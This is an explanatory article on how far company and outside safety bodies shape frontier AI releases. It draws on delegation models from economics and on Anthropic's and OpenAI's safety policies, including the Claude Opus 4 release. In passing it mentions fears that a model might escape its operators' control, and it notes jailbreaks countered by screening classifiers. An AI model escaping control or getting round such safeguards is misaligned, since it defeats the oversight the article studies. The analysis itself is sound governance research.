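# How the influence of safety bodies over frontier AI releases has grown and shrunk

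## What are the safety bodies, and what counts as having a say in a release?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies worry that a model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, or might escape the control of the people running it. So each has published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. Anthropic's came first, in September 2023. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

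Safety bodies apply these policies. They are the people, committees and organisations, inside or outside the company, who judge whether a model is safe to release. Their options when they judge a model unsafe to release vary widely and depend partly on when they first see it.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, then improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Employees then use the model inside the company, often to write code or do research, before customers get it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists the same three stages (research, internal deployment, external deployment), followed by incident response. A safety body can step in at any of these stages.

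During training, the decision is whether to continue. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI first applied the Critical label in *Path to Astra* in September 2026, to the cybersecurity skills of a model named Astra. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

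Companies' written policies require less before internal use than before public release. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment, but only for models with High cybersecurity capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Employees may have worked with the model for weeks before the analysis is published.

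The check before public release has the most detailed procedure. At OpenAI it starts with automated tests, whose results go into a "Capabilities Report" for an internal review group. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or recommend a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies or outside testing. If the model has crossed a threshold, a "Safeguards Report" must describe the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it and how well they work. The group then recommends release, asks for more evaluation, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes others. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

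After release, a safety body can still press for tighter safeguards, but customers already have the model. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, on a schedule separate from its releases. Under OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company considers every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models.

### The kinds of safety body

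Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSO and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

OpenAI's internal review group is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company. Management appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair.

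OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety bodies above management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee, oversees major releases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees, helps choose the company's directors and receives regular briefings on risk.

Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test a developer's models or review its reasoning. Government institutes do similar work. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's governance framework lists government agencies among the sources of feedback on risk but gives them no part in the release decision.

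### Formal and real authority

A charter or policy shows who has the right to decide, but that person or committee may not control the outcome. The standard distinction in economics comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In the paper's model, a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent investigates the options and recommends one. If the principal has learned enough about the options, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she approves the agent's recommendation, because anything she picked herself would probably be worse, and the agent then has real authority without formal authority.

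A board committee might have the power to veto any release but no testers of its own, and know only what is in a file that management sends two days before launch. In the release decision, the committee is the principal and management is the better-informed agent. If the committee works out the risks for itself with probability *E*, and management knows them with probability *e*, then the committee approves management's proposal on trust with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

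As an invented example, suppose that the committee knows enough to judge a plan in 10% of cases (*E*), that management does in 90% (*e*), and that the two sides would want the same thing 80% of the time. The committee then uses its own judgement in 10% of cases and approves management's plan on trust in 81%. In the other 9%, neither side knows enough and nothing goes ahead. A fifth of the approvals on trust, about 16% of all cases, are plans that the committee would have changed had it known more. If the committee got its own testers and *E* rose to 50%, with management's effort and the charter unchanged, the share of such plans would fall from 16% to 9% of all cases.

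Time matters for the same reason. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp them. They also show that a principal investigates less when the product will soon be obsolete, because each week of checking uses up a larger share of its useful life. Frontier models fit that description fairly well, since a rival can overtake them within months.

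A veto is still of some use to a committee that knows little. If some options would do real harm, and management can prove that its proposal isn't one of them, the committee can refuse to sign until it sees the proof. But the threat of a veto can also lead management to share less. In the model, when the two sides want very different things, an agent shares less with a principal who can overrule him than he would if the decision were his own, because he expects her to use what she learns against his proposal.

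The SAG is in the opposite position to this committee. It has no formal right to block anything. Under the OpenAI framework, management can decide without it, and it cannot "filibuster". But if executives lack the time or expertise to check its findings, they will mostly follow its advice, and the SAG will have real authority. Here management is the principal and the safety body is the agent, which is the usual arrangement inside these companies. Models of repeated delegation, such as Li, Matouschek and Powell's *Power Dynamics in Organizations*, address how long such influence lasts.

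### A scale of influence

A safety body's say in a release can range from reading about it to being able to prevent it. Six levels cover most of that range.

1. **Being informed.** The body learns what management has decided. Anthropic's board and the LTBT are normally here: the chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report, then share it and their decisions with both.
2. **Being consulted.** The body gives its view before the decision. Under its governance framework, OpenAI "may" seek the opinion of outside experts on a planned release, so the company chooses whether this happens.
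3. **Being able to ask for more evidence.** The SAG can request further evaluation. Since April 2026 the LTBT has been able to call for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of policy changes.
4. **Being able to delay.** In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) stated that the SSC can hold back a release until safety concerns are resolved.
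5. **Being able to stop.** Anthropic sometimes needs more than its executives' approval. If its case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk from rival models, the board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report.
6. **Holding a power that management cannot withdraw.** OpenAI made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in order to restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition. One obliges directors to consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. Management cannot drop that duty by editing a policy.

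The last step differs a little from the others because it concerns how long a power lasts. A body with a permanent right only to be briefed would still be weak, so the top of the scale means a power to delay or stop a release, and one that management cannot take away.

Most of the powers on the lower steps come from documents that the companies can rewrite, so a body can drop a step on the scale without anyone breaking a rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and management decides.

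### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders rarely see how a release decision is made. Even Anthropic's Risk Reports, which Williams and Freund welcome, depend largely on self-reporting, because the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outsiders therefore have to rely on six kinds of evidence, all of them partial.

Written powers are the easiest to check, and because companies publish successive versions of the documents, readers can often date a change to the day. Written powers establish that a body has formal authority, but not that anyone has used it, and some clauses guarantee very little. For example, OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluation of models that warrant deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible".

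Known delays are better evidence that a company may give something up over safety concerns. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. But the pause alone doesn't show whether the SAG recommended it, the SSC insisted on it, or management acted on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as background a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The incident could have led management to pause the run without any committee's involvement. Delays that companies never announce are also missing from the public record.

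The testing window is the time testers have with a model before release, and it limits what they can find. A shorter window may mean that management cares less about the results, but it may also mean that tests run faster or that testers saw an earlier version of the model. OpenAI gave its more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, so at least for testing by its own staff, faster tests and less concern from management could both be true.

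Depth of access matters as much as time. A tester who can only send questions to the finished model learns less than one who sees internal documents or a version without safeguards. When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, it gives them the Risk Report with only the redactions that the law or its legal rights require. This access is generous, but reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment. The chief executive and the RSO have usually approved the report by then. Access shows what reviewers could know, but showing that they affected the decision requires separate evidence.

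Deep staffing cuts at a safety body would be bad news, because a body with no people can't investigate anything, but reorganisations are harder to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. Outsiders can't infer much from a team's size when they can't agree on whether it exists.

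Anthropic's reviewers may publish their criticisms, including criticisms of how the company treated them, provided they don't disclose confidential information. Management can still overrule them, but that hurts its reputation somewhat. An evaluator's silence is weaker evidence than published criticism, because the evaluator may have nothing to complain about or may fear losing future work. The RSP addresses that fear by excluding reviewers who depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

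### Why few vetoes may mean either weakness or strength

The number of releases a safety body has blocked is an incomplete measure of its power, because people don't propose projects that they know will be refused. Aghion and Tirole suggest a similar measure, counting how often superiors overrule their agents, but they warn that the count needs correcting for this self-censorship.

A safety committee can influence releases without vetoing any. Suppose two companies each release twenty models, and their committees have identical voting records, with no vetoes. Company A's committee gets a thin file shortly before each launch and signs it. Company B's managers know that their committee will reject any model without well-tested safeguards, so they spend an extra month on the safeguards before seeking approval, and twice they abandon a release altogether. Company B's committee has therefore influenced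 every launch.

A committee can also have a clean record because the awkward question never reaches it. This can happen when a strict rule weakens the evidence that is supposed to trigger it. Under earlier versions of the RSP, a finding that a model had crossed a higher threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic later argued, as Williams and Freund recount, that this gave the company an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed.

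Telling these cases apart requires looking at what happened before the vote. Safeguards added late, delayed launches and withdrawn proposals suggest that managers take the committee seriously. Files that arrive at the last minute and plans that never change suggest that they don't. Aghion and Tirole also propose finding out who gets lobbied inside an organisation, since people lobby those with real authority. Most of this evidence is in internal records, and outsiders see only fragments of it.

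A rise in vetoes could mean that the committee has become stronger or that managers no longer understand its standards. If managers can predict what the committee will refuse, they will seldom ask for it, so vetoes should occur mostly when managers guess wrong.

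## What does the theory of repeated delegation predict?

Delegation theory began with a single decision. Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980) started the literature on how much freedom a principal should give an agent who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. The theory usually assumes that she can't pay him for choosing well, so she can only control which options he may choose from. Allowing more options lets him make better use of his knowledge, but also gives him more room to choose what he prefers over what she would want.

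### How much freedom for one decision

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model needs between zero and ten extra weeks of safety work, with every length equally likely. The safety body knows the right number but always wants two weeks more than management would. Management judges a rule by its average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. If management fixes the delay at five weeks in advance, the average squared error is 8.3. If the safety body chooses freely, the delay is always two weeks too long and the average is 4. The best rule lets the safety body choose any delay up to eight weeks. The safety body then adds two weeks when the model needs less than six and chooses eight weeks otherwise, which lowers the average to 2.9.

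Economists call this kind of rule, which permits any choice within a single unbroken range, "interval delegation." *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) showed that such a rule is the best available when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

The example assumes that management knows how often models need long delays, but nobody has much experience of that with frontier models. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, solved the problem for a principal who has no idea how likely each case is and wants to limit her worst possible loss. Their best rule has a default, then a gap, then a higher range whose limits are partly random. If the safety body wanted five extra weeks instead of two, it could always have a delay of about four weeks. Sometimes it could instead choose a delay of roughly six weeks or more, but it could never have five. The gap stops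 the safety body from asking for a little extra every time, because the higher range is worth choosing only when it wants a much longer delay.

These rules only work if the principal sticks to them after hearing from the agent. If the safety body asks for five weeks, management can work out that the model needs three, and will be tempted to grant three. Next time the safety body will ask for seven. A principal who can't bind herself may end up with very little control. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023), where the agent decides which projects to propose, a principal without commitment picks her favourite from his list. So he proposes only his own favourite, and she accepts it. *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (Li, 2023) reaches a similar result for a single project chosen over time. The principal can restrict the agent's current options but can't commit to future restrictions, and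 the agent can stay silent and wait. If he is patient enough, she gives him full freedom.

AI companies can rewrite most of their own safety rules, so a written rule constrains them only weakly. But management and its safety body will face another release in a few months, and each can base its behavior in the next release on what the other does in this one.

### Paying an adviser with future influence

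*Power Dynamics in Organizations* models a principal and an agent who deal with each other indefinitely. In every period, the agent privately learns which projects are available and recommends one. The principal, who has formal authority, then decides, and both have to put effort into the project. If they stop working together, both get nothing.

The principal and the agent have up to three projects to choose from. A default project gives both of them zero. The agent's preferred project is always available, and gives him a payoff of *B* and her a smaller payoff, *b*. The principal's preferred project reverses those payoffs, but it's available only with probability *p*, and only the agent knows when. If he recommends his own project, she can't tell whether hers was unavailable or he was being selfish. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next period matters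 compared with this one.

The paper describes four regimes, or standing arrangements between the two sides. The table gives the average payoffs per period, with numbers for *p* = 0.4, *B* = 2 and *b* = 1.

| Regime | What happens | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralization | The principal always chooses the default | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted empowerment | The principal accepts her own preferred project when the agent recommends it, and otherwise chooses the default | *pB* = 0.8 | *pb* = 0.4 |
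| Cooperative empowerment | The principal accepts every recommendation, and the agent recommends her preferred project whenever it is available | *pB* + (1 − *p*)*b* = 1.4 | *pb* + (1 − *p*)*B* = 1.6 |
| Unrestricted empowerment | The principal accepts every recommendation, and the agent always recommends his own preferred project | *b* = 1 | *B* = 2 |

Cooperation is the best regime for the principal, but the agent is tempted to cheat. When the principal's project is available, he can pretend it isn't and get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If they met only once, he would do this.

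*The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014), an early draft of the paper, used slightly different payoffs and considered two remedies. If the principal could see which projects were available, she could threaten to end the relationship the first time the agent cheated, so he would behave and she would never have to punish him. She could also pay him a bonus each time he chose her project. Without either remedy, she can judge him only by his record of recommendations, so she can't tell an honest agent who has a run of bad luck from a selfish one.

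What she can offer him is influence over later decisions. Let *u* be the agent's promised influence, measured as the average payoff per period that he can expect from now on. Part of it reaches him today, and the principal owes him the rest:

*u* = (1 − δ) × today's payoff + δ × new *u*

The online appendix to *Power Dynamics in Organizations* uses this equation to work out how much future influence she must promise him after each choice. If he picks her project, his promised influence becomes (*u* − (1 − δ)*b*)/δ. If he picks his own, it becomes (*u* − (1 − δ)*B*)/δ, which is lower. Promised influence therefore behaves like a debt, because whatever the principal doesn't provide today grows by a factor of 1/δ. An agent who takes the larger payoff now is promised less later, and the difference exactly offsets his gain from cheating, so he has no reason to cheat.

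The paper's first proposition describes how the relationship develops when the principal does as well as she can. The relationship starts with cooperative empowerment, and *u* rises when the agent picks her project and falls when he picks his own. Cooperation continues as long as *u* stays between two cut-offs. If *u* rises above the upper one, a lottery determines whether the agent gets unrestricted empowerment or cooperation continues, and if it falls below the lower one, a lottery determines whether he loses some of his power.

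According to the second proposition, cooperation lasts for a random but finite number of periods, and then one of the other three regimes holds forever. Unrestricted and restricted empowerment are always possible endings, while centralization is possible only for some values of the payoffs and δ.

The 2014 draft has a good explanation for something as extreme as a permanent reward or punishment. Rewards and punishments both hurt the principal, because she stops making good use of what the agent knows. The prospect of a reward motivates him just as well and does her no harm until she has to deliver it. So she puts off both for as long as she can, and by the time she acts, she owes him so much, or so little, that only a permanent change will do. In Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017), Powell advises managers to "backload their rewards as much as possible",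 and to do the same with punishments.

### A worked example

With the payoffs in the table and δ = 0.9, promised influence becomes (*u* − 0.1)/0.9 after the agent picks the principal's project and (*u* − 0.2)/0.9 after he picks his own. The upper cut-off is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9, and the lower one is 1.

Suppose *u* starts at 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration. If the principal's project is available and the agent picks it, he gets 0.1 today and his promised influence rises to 1.56. If he picks his own project instead, he gets 0.2 today and his promised influence falls to 1.44. Both choices are worth 1.5 to him overall. The next table shows what happens if he makes the same choice repeatedly.

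| Choices in a row | *u* if he always picks the principal's project | *u* if he always picks his own |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| 7 | (cut-off passed) | 0.95 |

After the agent chooses the principal's project six times, *u* has risen past 1.9, to 1.94. The lottery must leave his expected payoff unchanged, so it gives him unrestricted empowerment with a probability of 41% and otherwise returns *u* to 1.9. If he then chooses the principal's project once more, *u* reaches exactly 2 and he can do as he likes forever.

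After the agent has picked his own project seven times, *u* falls below 1, to 0.95. The lottery then imposes permanent restricted empowerment with a probability of only 8%, and otherwise returns *u* to 1. He can't recover from there, because picking the principal's project when *u* is 1 leaves it at 1: (1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1. Each time he picks his own project, he runs a 19% risk of permanent restriction. Cooperation lasts nine more periods on average, but from this point it can end only in permanent restriction.

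Runs this clean are rare. *u* usually wanders for longer, but it doesn't settle in the middle. Cooperation gives the agent an average payoff of 1.6 per period, and the principal's debt to him tends to grow when it is above that level and shrink when it is below.

The order of the agent's choices also affects how much power he ends up with. If he picks the principal's project three times and then his own three times, he ends at 1.57, but if he makes the same choices in the reverse order, he ends at 1.43. Early choices count for more because the debt they create has longer to grow.

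With these numbers, the relationship never reaches centralization. The appendix shows that centralization cannot occur when *B*/*b* is below (1 − δ*p*)/(1 − δ), and here *B*/*b* is 2 and the threshold is 6.4. With the same payoffs, this condition holds for any δ above 0.625. When the two sides care less about the future, each selfish-looking choice uses up more of the agent's promised influence, and the agent can lose all its power.

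The principal averages 1.4 per period while cooperation lasts, then gets either 1 or 0.8 forever, so she ends up worse off in both cases. The main example in Kellogg Insight is the Sears catalog, which once brought in much of the retailer's revenue. Its managers gained so much power that the company's leaders couldn't overrule them, even after analysts had argued for years that Sears should invest in its shops instead. In an extension of the model, the principal may likewise be slow to take up a new opportunity that everyone can see, or never do so, because she has already promised to let the agent have his way. The Sears story illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, since a loss-making division can survive for many other reasons.

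### A model in which autonomy shrinks

A promise of permanent power is valuable to the agent only if he believes the principal will keep it. *Repeated delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020) studies a case in which the agent has no reason to believe this.

In each period of the model in *Repeated delegation*, the principal either freezes spending, which gives both sides a payoff of zero, or lets the agent decide whether to adopt a project. She relies on him to tell whether the project is good or bad. She wants only good projects adopted, but he wants to adopt them all.

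If the agent passes up a bad project, the principal rewards him by letting some bad projects through later. The paper describes this arrangement as a budget that grows when the agent shows restraint and shrinks when he adopts a project. But the principal can't credibly promise to keep rewarding him forever, because bad projects cost her money and she can freeze spending whenever she likes.

As a result, the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time, though good behavior can win him more for a while. *Repeated Delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, relates this to the life cycle of an organization. A young one takes on many projects, including poor ones. As it matures, it takes on fewer and earns less in total, but gets a better return on each.

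### A model in which influence never settles

In *Relational Influence*, Rantakari (2016) also studied an agent who wants every project to go ahead, but gave the principal more information. A project is either good or mediocre. The agent makes a strong or a weak recommendation, and then both sides learn what the project would cost. The principal approves it if the cost is below a threshold, which is higher after a strong recommendation. She finds out how good the project was only if she approves it.

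A patient agent will tell the truth without any special treatment, because the principal stops trusting him once she catches him exaggerating. In one of Rantakari's examples, good projects are worth 0.8, mediocre ones 0.2, and 35% of projects are good. Under Rantakari's formula, the agent's discount factor must then be at least about 0.65 for him to tell the truth without special treatment. To keep a less patient agent honest, the principal approves some mediocre projects at a loss and adjusts the agent's future influence.

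The agent gains influence when he admits that a project is mediocre. For instance, a university department that admits its favourite job candidate is nothing special might get priority in next year's hiring. The agent loses influence when he makes a strong recommendation and the principal rejects it. She can't check what he told her, and he would exaggerate more often if rejected recommendations didn't reduce his influence. The loss is fairly small because she knows that honest agents get rejected too. If she accepts a strong recommendation and it proves correct, his influence doesn't change.

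Influence never reaches a final state in this model. Favoring or ignoring the agent does the principal steeply more harm as she moves further from her normal standard, so she prefers many small adjustments to one large one. The further the agent's influence has moved, the stronger the pull back towards the middle. Rantakari considered fully solving for the best possible arrangement computationally out of reach, so he worked out the direction of the changes and then computed a simplified version with three levels of influence. His prediction of endless fluctuation therefore has a weaker mathematical basis than the other papers' predictions of permanent power or inevitable decline.

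### Why the models disagree

The two models disagree about whether the agent's power can be permanent because they differ in what the principal gets if she always lets him have his way. In *Power Dynamics in Organizations*, the agent's favourite project still earns her 1 in every period. If she broke her promise, he would stop cooperating and she would get nothing, so he can believe her. In Lipnowski and Ramos's model, letting every bad project through can leave her worse off than a permanent freeze. The agent therefore can't believe a promise of permanent influence, and has to enjoy his influence before it ends.

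Rantakari points out that the models also differ in what the principal learns. In the other two models, she never learns how good the agent's advice was, so she can reward or punish him only for what he recommended. In Rantakari's model, she finds out whenever she takes the advice. The agent therefore faces no penalty for a true claim that she acts on, whereas in the other models he is penalized for getting his way even when he is honest.

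The agent's influence also depends on the choices the principal has. In Rantakari's model, she can make her standard for approval slightly stricter or looser. In the other two models, she can only follow the agent or not, which makes it harder to correct his influence gradually.

### From projects to releases

Economists developed these models to study investment budgets, hiring and product lines. None of them applied the models to AI safety, so what follows is an extrapolation. Here, management is the principal, the safety body is the agent, each period is a release decision, and the safety body's favoured project is a delay.

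When the theory in *Power Dynamics in Organizations* is applied to AI releases, management is the principal and its preferred project is a release on schedule. That project is "available" when the model is safe enough to release on time, which only the safety body knows. Under cooperative empowerment, the safety body approves every model that is safe enough and asks for a delay otherwise, and management follows its advice. Under unrestricted empowerment, the safety body can delay any release it likes. Under restricted empowerment, management still values the safety body's approval but responds to its objections by using a standard procedure. Under centralization, management uses that procedure every time.

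The theory's central problem applies well here. Management can't tell a needed delay from an overcautious one, and going through with a delay doesn't prove it was needed. If the company waits six weeks and nothing goes wrong, the extra work may have prevented a disaster or wasted time. Sometimes testers find a serious flaw during the delay, which is better evidence, but management may still argue that monitoring after release would have caught it.

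The theory predicts that even a careful, honest safety body can permanently lose much of its power. In the worked example, where 60% of models need a delay and the safety body never lies, this can happen if seven models in a row need one. It can happen even when management knows the safety body has been honest, because if management forgave every run of objections, a less honest safety body could delay every release without penalty.

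Lipnowski and Ramos's model can be applied to safety bodies by treating each delay as a project. The safety body would like to delay every release, and management wants only the delays that are needed. By letting some models go out on time, the safety body gains the freedom to delay later ones, including a few delays that management would have refused had it known more. A company that becomes more conservative in the model's sense approves fewer delays, so it will release its models faster.

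Rantakari's model fits less well because its principal learns the truth by following the advice, while an AI company is more likely to learn it by ignoring an objection. If the release causes harm, everyone can see that the safety body was right. If it causes none, management has only weak evidence that the objection was overcautious, since a dangerous model may do no harm for months. An overruled objection could therefore raise or lower a safety body's influence, depending on what happens after the release. Rantakari's result about candor is easier to apply. A safety body that admits when its case for a delay is weak should be taken more seriously when it says that the case is strong.

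Two of the assumptions in *Power Dynamics in Organizations* are doubtful in an AI company. The first is that the principal would rather let the agent have his way every time than end the relationship. A safety body that could delay every model indefinitely might ruin the company, so management might well prefer to do without it. Management could not then credibly promise the body permanent, unrestricted power, and Lipnowski and Ramos's model would be the better guide.

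The other doubtful assumption is that *b* is larger than *pB*, meaning that the principal does better by always giving in than by accepting only her own preferred project. That was true in the example, where *pB* was 0.8 and *b* was 1. But if nine models in ten were safe to release on schedule, *pB* would be 1.8, and management would lose much less by ignoring objections. The appendix gives a different condition under which cooperation still comes first, but it isn't always met. A safety body may therefore be in a weaker position when most models are safe, even if the rare dangerous one would do enormous harm.

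The discount factor, δ, depends partly on whether the two sides expect to be working together at the next release. If the safety body has a 10% chance of losing its staff or its role before each release, δ can't be higher than 0.9. If the chance is 40%, δ can't be higher than 0.6, which is low enough in the worked example that the appendix no longer rules out centralization. Frequent reorganisations would weaken a safety body even between them, because promises of future influence would be worth less to it. More frequent releases would have the opposite effect, since the next decision would come sooner.

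The cash bonus in the 2014 draft would not work for safety staff at an AI company. If the company paid them extra each time they approved a release, nobody would believe their approvals. Influence is one of the few rewards a company can offer them without making their advice worthless.

### Predictions

The models lead to five predictions about releases. The second, third and fourth come from different models and can't all hold for the same safety body.

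1. Assent earns influence and objection spends it. A safety body that has let several models go out on time should find that management takes its next objection more seriously. One that has objected repeatedly should find the opposite, even if its objections were sound. All three models support some form of this, although in Rantakari's a strong objection costs influence only when management overrules it.

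2. End states are permanent. After a period of give and take, management either defers to the safety body on every release or stops acting on its objections, and neither side's later behavior changes that. This comes from *Power Dynamics in Organizations*. A safety body that lost its influence and then won it back would be strong evidence against it.

3. Autonomy declines. If Lipnowski and Ramos's model applies, a safety body may gain room to delay releases for a while, but will have less of it in the long run, however well it behaves. Evidence for this would be a gradual tightening of management's attitude to delays without any obvious failure by the safety body.

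4. Influence fluctuates. Rantakari's model implies small rises and falls with no final state. Influence should go up after the safety body concedes that a case for delay is weak and down after management rejects a strong objection, and very high or very low influence should tend to return towards the middle.

5. Similar companies diverge through early chance events. Two companies with the same competitors, laws and quality of staff may end up with safety bodies of very different strength, because one of them happened to build several models in its first years that needed a delay. This follows from *Power Dynamics in Organizations*, and it means that a company can't easily copy a rival's arrangement, since its own safety body would see the change as a broken promise.

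## How has the say of Anthropic's internal safety bodies changed?

Since October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have decided together whether the company releases a model. Their formal authority has hardly changed, but Anthropic dropped two related rules in February 2026. One committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, and the other required it to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) about its main release decisions before acting on them. Two months later, Anthropic gave the LTBT some new powers, though none of them covers an ordinary release.

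Anthropic has published nine versions of the RSP. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current one.

| Version | Who judges thresholds and releases | What the board and the LTBT do | If safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Staff run tests chosen in advance, and some results lead automatically to stricter safeguards | The board approves the tests in advance | Anthropic pauses |
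| 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | The chief executive and the RSO | Both bodies hear of a decision before the company acts on it | Anthropic restricts release and further training, unless temporary measures protect equally well |
| 3.0 and 3.1 (February and April 2026) | The chief executive and the RSO | Both hear of a decision after the executives approve it, but must approve it themselves if the case depends largely on the risk from rival models | Anthropic may pause, but has to delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
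| 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The chief executive and the RSO | As in 3.0, and the LTBT can also call for an outside review and must approve the reviewers | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) set the same procedure for changing the policy. The board can reject a change, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can only argue against it.

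### From fixed tests to executive judgement

Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to repeat its tests every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to several small breaches in the first year. One round was three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to show the required safety margin. The company judged that none of this had created much risk and concluded it needed a more flexible policy. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests to six months.

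Version 2.0 also replaced the fixed tests with a requirement that staff show a model was well short of each capability threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the RSO judged whether staff had made their case, then sent their decision, the evidence and any internal feedback to the board and the LTBT "before moving forward". Version 2.0 set no minimum notice period, so the board might have had anywhere from hours to weeks to object.

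Under version 2.2 of the policy, the RSO could on his own order a full assessment of any model and, if a model was only just below a threshold, limit further training until stricter safeguards were in place. He shared the release decision with the chief executive, but the policy had no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. His listed duties included approving releases, so he could presumably block one, though the company could replace him.

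### A co-founder as Responsible Scaling Officer

In October 2024, Jared Kaplan took over as RSO from Sam McCandlish. Both are Anthropic co-founders who already had another executive job, Kaplan as chief science officer and McCandlish as chief technology officer.

As a co-founder, Kaplan is well placed to win an argument with Amodei, the chief executive. He can check a test result himself, and he will probably still be at the company for the next release, so promises of future influence matter to him. But as chief science officer he also helps build the models he has to judge as RSO, and as a founder he gains when they sell. If he and Amodei want nearly the same thing, unlike the two sides in the delegation models, they will seldom disagree, and a record without open conflict won't show how much power the RSO has.

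An RSO with another full-time job also has to rely on his staff. From January 2025 one of them was Holden Karnofsky, who had helped devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the writing of version 3.0.

The RSP requires Anthropic to have an RSO but doesn't protect the RSO from dismissal. It does contain some checks on the RSO. Under version 2.2, employees reported suspected breaches of the policy to the RSO. Since version 3.0, they have also been able to report them to at least one executive who doesn't work for the RSO, and Anthropic has to give the board quarterly updates on all such reports.

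### The old rules at work

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, which no earlier Claude model had needed. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required them because the company could no longer make a good enough case that the model couldn't significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, though it hadn't established that the model could. Nine months later, according to Karnofsky, the evidence still didn't settle the question, even after a large randomised trial.

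Anthropic expected the standard's new safeguards against theft of the model to require the work of roughly 5–10% of its employees. The standard also covered jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. To stop them, Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, seven months before the release.

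Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the RSP. The work needed help from many departments that had other priorities, and the RSO met with them regularly to coordinate it. If Karnofsky is right, the RSO influenced the release of Opus 4 without vetoing anything, because the company prepared for a requirement it knew was coming.

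Anthropic also narrowed that security requirement shortly before it applied. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, eight days before the release, no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that run the model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but the chief executive and the RSO both propose changes to the standard and decide whether the company has met it, so they could loosen the standard before judging compliance.

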